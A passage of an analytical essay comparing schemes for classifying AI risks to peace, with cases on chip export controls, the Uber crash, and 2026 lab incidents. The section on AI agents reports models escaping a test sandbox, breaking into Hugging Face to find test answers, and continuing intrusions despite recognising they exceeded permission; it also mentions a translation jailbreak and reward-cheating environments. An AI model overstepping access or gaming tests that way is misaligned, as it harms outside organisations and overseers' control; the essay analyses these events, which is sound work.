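SIPRI's second scenario is "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much thinking to AI that they lose skills and the ability to make moral and critical judgements. A hostile state could exploit this, because people who rely on an AI system are more likely to follow advice that serves someone else's interests.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that researchers pay too little attention to how a society becomes dependent on AI. People may use AI tools for uncertain decisions that the tools handle badly, and these individual choices can reinforce each other until the problem affects the whole society.

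Kilian describes how this might happen in an intelligence agency. Analysts have far more data than they can read, so they have good reason to let AI choose what deserves attention. They then study the patterns the system has found and may neglect others. If their conclusions go back into the system, its next suggestions become narrower, and eventually it is unclear whether the government or the software sets the priorities. The same could happen in other countries. Kilian worries that as governments lost trust in each other's decisions, the informal contacts that help them calm a crisis would suffer.

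The best evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors then worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients.

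People can lose a skill without losing their judgement. Most people who use calculators have become worse at long division, without serious harm to society. A greater worry is that officials could stop checking the advice they get, even if they remain able to check it.

### Minerals, water and data labour

SIPRI's third scenario concerns the minerals, energy, water and data labour that go into AI. Much of the mining and labelling takes place in the Global South, often with weak environmental and labour protections. SIPRI argues that the resulting damage can fuel unrest, political instability and conflict over land, water or minerals.

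Good evidence links minerals to violence. Nicolas Berman and colleagues found that in Africa between 1997 and 2010, violence near mines increased when the world price of the minerals rose. They estimated that rising prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries in that period. In the eastern Congo, the M23 rebels have earned money by taxing coltan, an ore containing a metal used in many electronic components.

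AI's share of the responsibility is much harder to establish. SIPRI's examples are lithium and cobalt, but most of the world's lithium and much of its cobalt go into batteries, especially for electric cars. The wars in the Congo also began long before the AI boom. AI adds to the demand for minerals, but so far it is probably a small part of the problem SIPRI describes.

Water disputes are easier to trace because a data centre has an identifiable owner and location. Residents of Santiago, Chile, objected to a data centre that Google planned during a long drought. A court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google said it would redesign it to use less water. This was a political conflict over a resource, but the courts handled it peacefully.

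The conditions of data workers are also well documented. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make OpenAI's models safer. Kenyan content moderators responded by suing and forming a union. Low pay and disturbing work are serious harms whether or not they endanger peace, and a framework about peace and security may give governments the wrong reason to act on them.

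Unequal development can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train their models mostly on English and other widely used languages. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that anyone with a translation program could get around GPT-4's safety features by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

### Open and restricted models

In SIPRI's fourth scenario, both releasing advanced models and restricting them could endanger peace. Open release, which lets anyone download and change a model, could help criminals and could help armed forces that are behind in AI catch up.

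Kilian adds that developers cannot recall an open model or force its users to install a fix, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it a little more. A state that builds such a model into its defence systems depends on the developer's safety standards, as do other countries whose networks connect to those systems.

Restricting access to AI models also creates dangers. It concentrates power in the companies and countries that own the best models, which is LeCun's main argument for openness. SIPRI warns that states without access may feel inferior and respond with trade measures or destabilising military programmes.

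SIPRI considers both views plausible and concludes that the spread of AI will have geopolitical consequences "regardless of how it is done". That is probably true, but it doesn't help a government choose a policy, because it applies to all of them. Asking which danger is larger for a particular model would be more useful. Openness is a matter of degree, as Kilian notes, so a developer could publish a small specialised model and limit access to its most capable one.

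The United States and China are both becoming more restrictive about Chinese open AI models. The Trivium China Podcast describes Beijing as moving to limit their spread abroad and Washington as limiting their entry into the United States. It also discusses reports that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls.

### The contest over chips and models

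The rivalry over AI chips provides the fullest evidence of how states react when they fear falling behind. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted the advanced chips and chip-making equipment that Chinese companies can buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the aim is to limit the computing power those companies can use to develop leading AI models for both civilian and military purposes.

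The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A year after the rule came out, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

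Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 H200 chips, which is small by the standards of companies that train leading models. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

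US officials fear that advanced chips will be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for sending them to these countries, with an exception for many American companies. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. At the same time, BIS formally abolished the unenforced controls on AI models.

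China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. After the summit, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

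China had already proposed its own export controls in October. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or important information infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It also covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreign customers could still send requests to a model over the internet (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

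The timing of China's draft export controls makes retaliation against American pressure plausible, although Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes them as routine management not directed at any country, a claim governments often make. But China now has AI technology worth protecting, so it might have drafted similar controls without any American pressure.

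The UN General Assembly resolution that SIPRI lists among China's responses to the American chip controls was partly a response to older grievances. The resolution criticises multilateral export controls, and China secured a first version of it in December 2021, ten months before BIS issued the chip controls in October 2022.

The United States and China also disagree about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

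*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, restricting chips alone will not preserve an American lead, and Washington will have more reason to restrict access to American models.

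In October the US government also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

These observed reactions support SIPRI's claim that states respond to unequal access with political and commercial measures, and none of them is military. There is much less evidence for the predicted danger that the rivalry will make armed conflict more likely. American officials would say that the controls make war less likely by slowing the modernisation of China's armed forces. The loosening in January and the summit in November also show that the two governments can avoid answering every hostile step with another.

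Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is probably where this contest could lead most directly to war. Some analysts argue that if China lacked access to those chips, it would have less to lose from a war over the island. Others reply that a war would still devastate China's trade, and that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry. Nobody can yet show that chip controls have changed Chinese military plans.

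### Feedback loops

The contest over chips is also one of Kilian's main examples of a feedback loop. He divides structural risks into three categories. In the first, existing conditions make a danger from AI more likely, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. In the second, an AI system changes society or relations between states, for instance by making nuclear forces easier to find. The third covers harmful feedback loops, in which causes and effects reinforce each other. The first two closely follow Clarke and Whittlestone, and Kilian added the third. He admits that it is often hard to say where a loop begins.

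Kilian's account of the chip rivalry, revised in May 2025, begins with China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and its army. This policy makes Western governments distrust Chinese technology companies, so the United States restricts their access to chips. The restrictions encourage a black market and lead China to develop its own chip industry faster. Meanwhile, each government invests more in AI for security reasons, which puts more pressure on companies to release products quickly.

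Kilian attributes the restrictions to the US Chips Act, which mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States. They actually came from BIS's export controls, but this correction doesn't change how the loop works. The November 2026 rule fits the loop well because its stated purpose is to close off ways around earlier controls, but the loop alone gives no reason to expect the loosening of January 2026.

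Kilian traces these loops to trust, power and incentives, and looks for these drivers at every level from individuals to the whole world. This can help a government decide where to intervene. In the chip rivalry, for example, it could work to reduce distrust between the two states or change what companies gain from a hasty release. But the drivers are so broad that almost any political event involves at least one of them, so finding one in a case explains little by itself.

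Some feedback loops have an obvious point at which they can be interrupted. During the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because automated trading systems reacted to each other's sales. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Kilian recommends similar safeguards for AI systems, such as backups and ways to isolate infected networks. It is harder to imagine a similar pause for two rival governments, though a summit may sometimes provide one.

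### Testing structural claims

A sceptic could object that nobody can test claims about structural risk, because the causal chains are long, the harms have many other possible causes, and a believer can always say that the harm has not arrived yet. Kilian concedes that measuring structural risk seems implausible, or at least difficult and imprecise.

He proposes an index that would combine measures of how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, how well governments regulate it, and how much people depend on it. Analysts would put the measures on a common scale and could use the results to set up simulations of how states and companies might behave. The index would track change consistently from year to year. But someone would have to decide how much weight to give each measure, and there are no past AI-driven wars to check those weights against. A high score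 might only show that a country uses a lot of AI.

Analysts learn more from a scenario if they split it into causal steps and say in advance what evidence would count against each step. Berman and colleagues did something similar by comparing violence near mines as mineral prices changed.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Automation leads to unrest | Regions where AI replaces many workers have no more unrest or support for antagonistic parties than similar regions where it does not |
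| Gaps in AI make states more aggressive | States that fall behind in AI do not arm faster or take more military risks than similar states that keep up |
| Dependence weakens judgement | People who have used AI for years make decisions without it as well as similar people who never used it |
| AI's demand for resources causes conflict | Violence and protest do not increase near mines and data centres when AI companies' demand grows |
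| Open models help attackers | Attacks do not increase after developers release more capable open models |
| Restrictions provoke dangerous responses | States that lose access to chips or models respond only with trade measures and investment at home |

Some of these tests are practical now. Researchers could study workers' judgement within a few years, and they could compare unrest across regions, which differ enough in their industries to make this possible. The claims about states are harder to test, because only a few states compete at the frontier of AI and each has many other reasons to arm itself. A single comparison would rarely be conclusive, but repeated failures to find an effect should lower a government's concern.

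The nuclear scenario is the hardest to test because researchers cannot wait for a nuclear war to learn whether AI made it more likely, but they can observe what governments do with their weapons. If tracking software improved for another decade and states with small arsenals left their forces largely unchanged, this would suggest that they do not feel the pressure the scenario predicts.

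## Cases that fit more than one category

The three categories have different criteria. A harm counts as misuse if someone intended it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a harm an accident if it came from an AI system that did not behave as its makers intended. They call a risk structural if it would have stayed about as high even if the actor in question had behaved differently.

Answering any one of these three questions doesn't settle the other two. Yes-or-no answers therefore give eight possible combinations, but there are only three labels to describe them.

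| Did someone intend the harm? | Did the system behave as its makers intended? | Would the risk have stayed about as high had this actor behaved otherwise? | Example | Labels that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One of thousands of fraudsters clones a voice with ordinary software | Misuse, structural |
| Yes | Yes | No | A dictator hunts dissidents with a face-recognition system built for that, and his likely successor would not | Misuse |
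| Yes | No | Yes | One of many gangs tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code that it should refuse to write | Misuse, accident, structural |
| Yes | No | No | A spy with rare access corrupts a model's training data so that it fails in a crisis | Misuse, accident |
| No | Yes | Yes | One of several rival states buys software that tracks missile launchers | Structural |
| No | Yes | No | The recommender algorithm of the only popular social network makes its users more hostile | None |
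| No | No | Yes | A chatbot misdates war footage, and its competitors make the same error | Accident, structural |
| No | No | No | One careless laboratory's model shuts down a power grid | Accident |

Only three of the eight patterns get exactly one label. The recommender algorithm gets none, because it works as intended, nobody means any harm and one company could fix it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could broaden "structural" to include it, since the algorithm changes the environment in which people argue about politics, but then the label would no longer imply that changing one actor makes little difference. SIPRI's definition covers the algorithm by counting side effects as accidental risks, but it also makes the tracking software, a clear structural case in the table, an accidental risk.

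The question about a single actor is the hardest to answer with a plain yes or no, because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise and the answer can depend on which actor one picks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wrote only that the risk would "basically" be unchanged.

### A video of a missile launch

Suppose two hostile nuclear-armed states, Northland and Southland, are in a border crisis. A video of a Southland missile launch spreads online. Northland puts its nuclear forces on high alert, Southland notices and does the same, and a mistake on either side could now start a war. The versions that follow differ only in how this outcome comes about.

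In the first case, an intelligence agent from a third country wants the two states to fight, so he fakes the launch with a commercial video generator. The generator works as designed. Without the agent there would be no convincing fake, because he has pictures of the launch site that nobody else has. This is misuse under both definitions, assuming that the generator's makers would object to its being used to start a war.

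In a version of this case without the agent, the video is genuine but shows a test from three years ago, and the person who posted it believed it was new. An aide to Northland's defence minister asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot wrongly confirms that the launch took place that morning. Other chatbots would have dated the video correctly. This time nobody intended harm and a system failed at its job, so the case is an accident under both definitions.

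In another version, the video is real and new. Southland has launched a research rocket out to sea and publishes the footage to prove that the rocket is flying away from Northland. But Northland's leaders have seen so many fakes that they no longer accept any recording as evidence, and they cannot yet tell from radar where the rocket is going. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this structural, because no AI system misleads anyone that morning and no single forger or company could have preserved the leaders' trust by behaving better.

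Something similar happened without AI in January 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached them. The Northland case differs because the reassuring evidence arrives but nobody believes it.

SIPRI classifies the loss of trust in official information during a crisis as an accidental risk because it attributes the distrust to chatbots' accumulated errors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes almost the same chain of events as a risk with structural causes. Language models make misinformation easier to produce, people stop trusting what they read online, and governments then find it harder to coordinate in a global crisis. The post adds that some malice is also involved, since somebody has to want the misinformation. The right category therefore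 depends on why leaders lost trust, which may have happened years earlier and for several reasons.

The last case is the misdated video again, with only the chatbot's history changed. Its maker had planned two months of tests on breaking news but cut them to two weeks because a rival had released first. The rival had also tested too little, so its chatbot would have given the aide the same wrong answer. This is still an accident, because the system failed. But it now has a structural cause too, because the risk would have been about as high even if this one company had tested properly. The structural claim would be much weaker if the rival's chatbot had been good, because the aide might have used that one instead.

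An investigator with only the video and the chatbot's answer could not tell the two chatbot versions apart. The difference would be in the companies' release schedules and internal messages.

### Uber's fatal crash

The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is unusually well documented, though it had nothing to do with international peace. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the crash on commercial pressure, which they say led engineers to switch off the emergency brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports part of that account but shows that the rest is more complicated.

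The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements at each change, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The commentators who initially blamed the car's vision system were therefore partly right.

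The car also had two braking systems, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe conflate. Uber had deactivated Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Uber's own software could brake, but in an emergency it first waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually.

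A rough calculation suggests that the design mattered a lot. In the last 1.2 seconds the car covered a little over 22 metres. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to bring it from 43 mph to a stop in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 mph.

Uber gave technical reasons for both decisions. It told the NTSB that it held back hard braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Streetsblog USA reports that, according to Uber, Volvo's system was designed for a human driver and was not compatible with Uber's software at the time. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, so the incompatibility was not permanent. These reasons don't rule out commercial pressure, because needless braking not only endangers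 the traffic behind the car but also makes a poor impression on a chief executive who is thinking of closing the project.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention competition, though. The NTSB cites the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributes to an "inadequate safety culture", as well as Herzberg crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The absence of competition from these findings is only weak evidence against Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, since the NTSB investigates safety rather than business strategy.

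Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). This decision fits the paper's account better. But other companies competing in the same market, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators, so the market did not force Uber to use one.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. It also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A different operator might have saved Herzberg that night, but the test programme would have remained about as dangerous. Different managers could have made the whole programme safer by keeping the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking. The structural description, in which no single actor makes much difference,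 therefore fits the operator's situation better than the company's.

### The AI agents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic responded by checking 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so Claude had not needed to escape it.

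No person intended these intrusions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their permission and carried on, while others refused to take part. Whether the agents that carried on intended harm is debatable, but SIPRI, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, defined misuse with human actors in mind.

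OpenAI's models clearly did not behave as intended, but Anthropic's case is less clear. The company had told Claude to break into a simulated target and had said that it had no internet access, so Claude mostly assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the test. But one of the three models had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

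A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models themselves. The models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them keep believing in the simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The intrusions were the same as in July, but Anthropic's answer to whether its models had malfunctioned changed from mostly no to partly yes.

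Either company could probably have prevented its own incidents. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not these tests. It later improved its monitoring using what the investigation had revealed, and found that the system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed warning signs as early as late May. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. But the wider risk extends beyond any one company. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

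Some evidence suggests that competition contributed. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic suspects that flaws it missed, including some that reward cheating, contributed to the later incidents. In the same statement, it called for coordinated pacing across the industry to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". However, it did not say that a rival's progress had caused the backlog, and a company has an interest in an explanation that spreads responsibility across its industry. The freeze also shows that Anthropic could slow down on its own, as it did in April, months before anyone discovered the intrusions. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also still on hold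 in late August.

Nobody has linked these incidents to a conflict between states, but similar incidents could plausibly start one. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. If the agents had broken into a foreign defence ministry during a crisis, that government could have spent four days not knowing who was attacking it.

European officials are still deciding how to treat the incidents. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, but a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. The legal dispute involves a distinction missing from the three labels, between research and other uses of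 AI. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these cases, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

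| Case | SIPRI | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's crash | Accidental (a failure) | Accident with structural causes | Whether competition or Uber's own poor safety culture explains the disabled brakes |
| OpenAI's agents | Accidental (a failure, and a step towards loss of control) | Accident, possibly with structural causes | Whether a slower race would have led to better safeguards |
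| Anthropic's agents | Accidental (a failure) | Accident, possibly with structural causes | How far the models malfunctioned and how far they followed a badly prepared test |

SIPRI's label is the same in every row, so it barely helps distinguish the cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach identifies a possible further cause, but the entries about that cause are the least certain in the table.

### Does sorting mixed cases achieve anything?

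*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* described the Uber crash as an accident. A reader objected that the engineers must have realised that they were making the car less safe. Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, but had come to think that sorting harms by their main cause mostly adds confusion, because harms often mix malice, incompetence and incentives, and it is unclear what it means for one of them to be "mostly" to blame.

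The word "mostly" causes trouble when a harm needs several causes. Suppose Northland goes on alert only if someone forges a video, a chatbot confirms it and the leaders act before checking further. If the chance of a forgery is 10%, the chance that the chatbot then confirms it is 20% and the chance that the leaders then act is 30%, the chance of an alert is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Halving any one of the three figures halves the chance of an alert, and reducing any one to zero prevents it. No cause is therefore responsible for more of the risk than the others, even though the figures differ.

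The word "mostly" makes more sense for many separate harms than for a single one. If 70 out of 100 false alarms began with a forgery and 30 with an honest mistake, false alarms could fairly be described as mostly due to misuse. The objection is right about single events that need several causes at once, including the Uber crash and probably most wars, but weaker when the question is what usually starts a certain kind of harm.

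Another commenter on the post praises the scale lawyers use, which runs from intent to pure accident. It better describes what a particular person knew and wanted, but it doesn't account for incentives. Someone using it would classify the chatbot's maker as reckless and leave out the rival that had released first.

The labels are still useful as prompts if people ask all three questions about every case and do not stop at the first label that fits. After the Uber crash, for example, early commentators blamed the vision system and overlooked the brakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked for incentives and found a plausible reason for the disabled brakes, but their account leaves out that the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Someone who asked only about intent would have found nobody who wanted to hurt her, and might have stopped there. Even a case that looks like plain misuse,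 such as the fake Slovak recording, may also stem from what social networks reward.

Clarke advised people to consider all three kinds of cause, so would probably accept this use of the categories. But a determined investigator can find an incentive behind almost anything, so the claim that an accident had a structural cause should require evidence as strong as the claim that a sensor was faulty. In the Uber case, that evidence might be a message in which a manager cites a competitor as a reason to disable the brakes.

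Such evidence is hard to get because outside investigators tend to examine what a system did rather than why its developers were rushing. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study its models' behaviour, and worked with the security company CrowdStrike to determine what the agents had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. Neither assignment, as OpenAI described them, covered the commercial pressure on its test schedule.

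## Other classifications of AI risk compared

Mixed cases are difficult partly because of where the boundaries between the three categories fall, and other researchers have drawn those boundaries differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks. On average, each document covers only about a third of the 24 kinds of risk found across the collection. Five schemes are especially useful to compare with SIPRI's, including the one that Slattery and colleagues built from their collection.

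### Five schemes and what they are for

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives governments a shared account of the evidence on general-purpose AI, without recommending policies. It divides risks by what goes wrong: someone uses AI maliciously, a system malfunctions, or the widespread use of AI causes systemic harm. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on jobs and people's autonomy as systemic.

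Bengio and colleagues' classification is the closest of the five to SIPRI's, but the two differ on side effects. A side effect like the combustion engine's is not a malfunction, so it fits their systemic category, whereas SIPRI classifies it as accidental.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, groups risks by the precautions they require, which depend largely on who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment and nobody in mistakes. The fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This test extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, which was about single people, to include single AI systems. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper.

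*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a wide audience, divides possible catastrophes into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or let them make decisions. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations developing it. In the fourth group, rogue AIs, the cause is within the AI system, which might pursue a flawed goal or seek power. The paper proposes different measures for each group, such as restricted access against malicious use and international coordination against a race.

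Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, divide societal-scale harms by who is accountable for them, in order to find overlooked risks and suitable remedies. They borrowed their method from safety engineers, who trace possible failures through a tree of questions:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
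2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the result was "worse than expected".
4. If they did, did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. If they did, were they acting mainly for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

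Slattery and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary because authors often use the same word for different risks, or different words for the same risk. The March 2026 edition of their repository contains 1,725 risks. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). They code the cause of each risk by entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment), with an "other" option for each. They also sort the risks by type of harm or hazard into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

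They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. Intentional and unintentional causes account for 35% each, and 62% of the risks arise after deployment, compared with 13% before it. These figures reflect what authors have written about, and a risk that appears in ten documents can be counted ten times. They don't measure how likely or severe the risks are.

### Systemic and structural

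The words "systemic" and "structural" have different histories, and a risk can be one without being the other, but many people use them as synonyms. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses both words for risks whose causes interact through feedback loops and cascades.

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes a Bank for International Settlements definition, under which trouble in the financial system is systemic only if it threatens "serious negative consequences for the real economy". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise uses the term for events that affect an entire system or large parts of it. "Systemic" therefore describes how far a harm spreads, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structural" to describe where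 a risk comes from.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted flights around the world. The harm was systemic, but CrowdStrike could have prevented it by testing the update properly, so it does not count as a structural risk. Conversely, if competition leads every maker of delivery robots to skimp on testing and one robot injures a pedestrian, the cause is structural but the harm is not systemic.

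The two often coincide, because dependence on a single supplier is a structural condition that lets one fault spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns that critical services relying on the same AI model could fail together.

EU law gives "systemic risk" a third meaning. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, the AI Act calls a system "high-risk" mainly because of its intended use, such as evaluating job candidates. The Act reserves "systemic risk" for general-purpose models, whose capabilities could have widespread effects before anyone deploys them for a particular purpose. According to Chin, the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for these models are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

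SIPRI would classify loss of control as an accidental risk and the other three EU systemic risks as misuse. None of the four is structural, so EU law on systemic risk does not necessarily cover races between states or mass unemployment.

### Four risks under each scheme

Where a source does not discuss one of these risks directly, the entry follows from its definitions.

| Scheme | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss of control | Race between states | Job losses leading to unrest |
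|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Misuse | Accidental | Structural | Structural |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | No section of its own | Systemic |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural | Structural |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use or AI race | Rogue AI | AI race | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Weaponisation or wilful indifference | Depends on what the developers expected | Diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility |
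| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intent and timing vary | Human, unintentional, timing varies | Human, unintentional, after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Competitive dynamics | Inequality and declining job quality |

The schemes are most alike in how they classify job losses. All of them treat the harm as unintended, and most trace it to something larger than one person or system. Hendrycks and colleagues are the most specific about the cause, arguing that a company that keeps its human workers may lose out to one that replaces them. But several of the schemes don't cover what unemployment might lead to. Chin describes the political instability that might result as a second-order effect, and observes that writers on AI risk often neglect such effects.

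This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifications are not independent. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they explain diffusion of responsibility, and Dafoe helped write Google DeepMind's paper.

The classifications differ most in where they place loss of control. SIPRI and Bengio et al. group it with ordinary errors, while Google DeepMind and Hendrycks et al. have a separate category for AI systems that act against people's wishes. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a Chinese framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also separates loss of control from accidents.

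Some of this movement occurs because "loss of control" can mean two things. Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which a single AI system takes over, from a gradual one, in which society hands more and more work to many systems. In the table, the term refers to the sudden kind. The gradual kind resembles SIPRI's scenario of human enfeeblement, which is a structural risk.

The category of a cyberattack can depend on the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues classify a criminal's attack as malicious use, but they discuss cyberwarfare under the AI race because states adopt AI weapons out of fear of their rivals.

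Critch and Russell's questions give a stranger result because they concern the technology's creators. If a criminal uses a commercial model whose developer foresaw the danger but wished nobody harm, the fourth question leads to wilful indifference. Yet one of their examples of criminal weaponisation is delivery-drone software that someone repurposes to deliver explosives, although its creators presumably meant no harm. SIPRI's definition of misuse, by contrast, covers the repurposed drone but leaves out WormGPT, a chatbot built for fraud that clearly fits criminal weaponisation.

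Bengio and colleagues' chapter on risks has no section on the race between states, probably because they focus on new risks from the most capable models. They narrowed the scope after the 2025 edition, which had also covered environmental effects, privacy, bias and copyright. A foreign ministry that used their headings as a checklist could therefore overlook one of the likelier ways civilian AI could lead to war.

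### What the other schemes bring out

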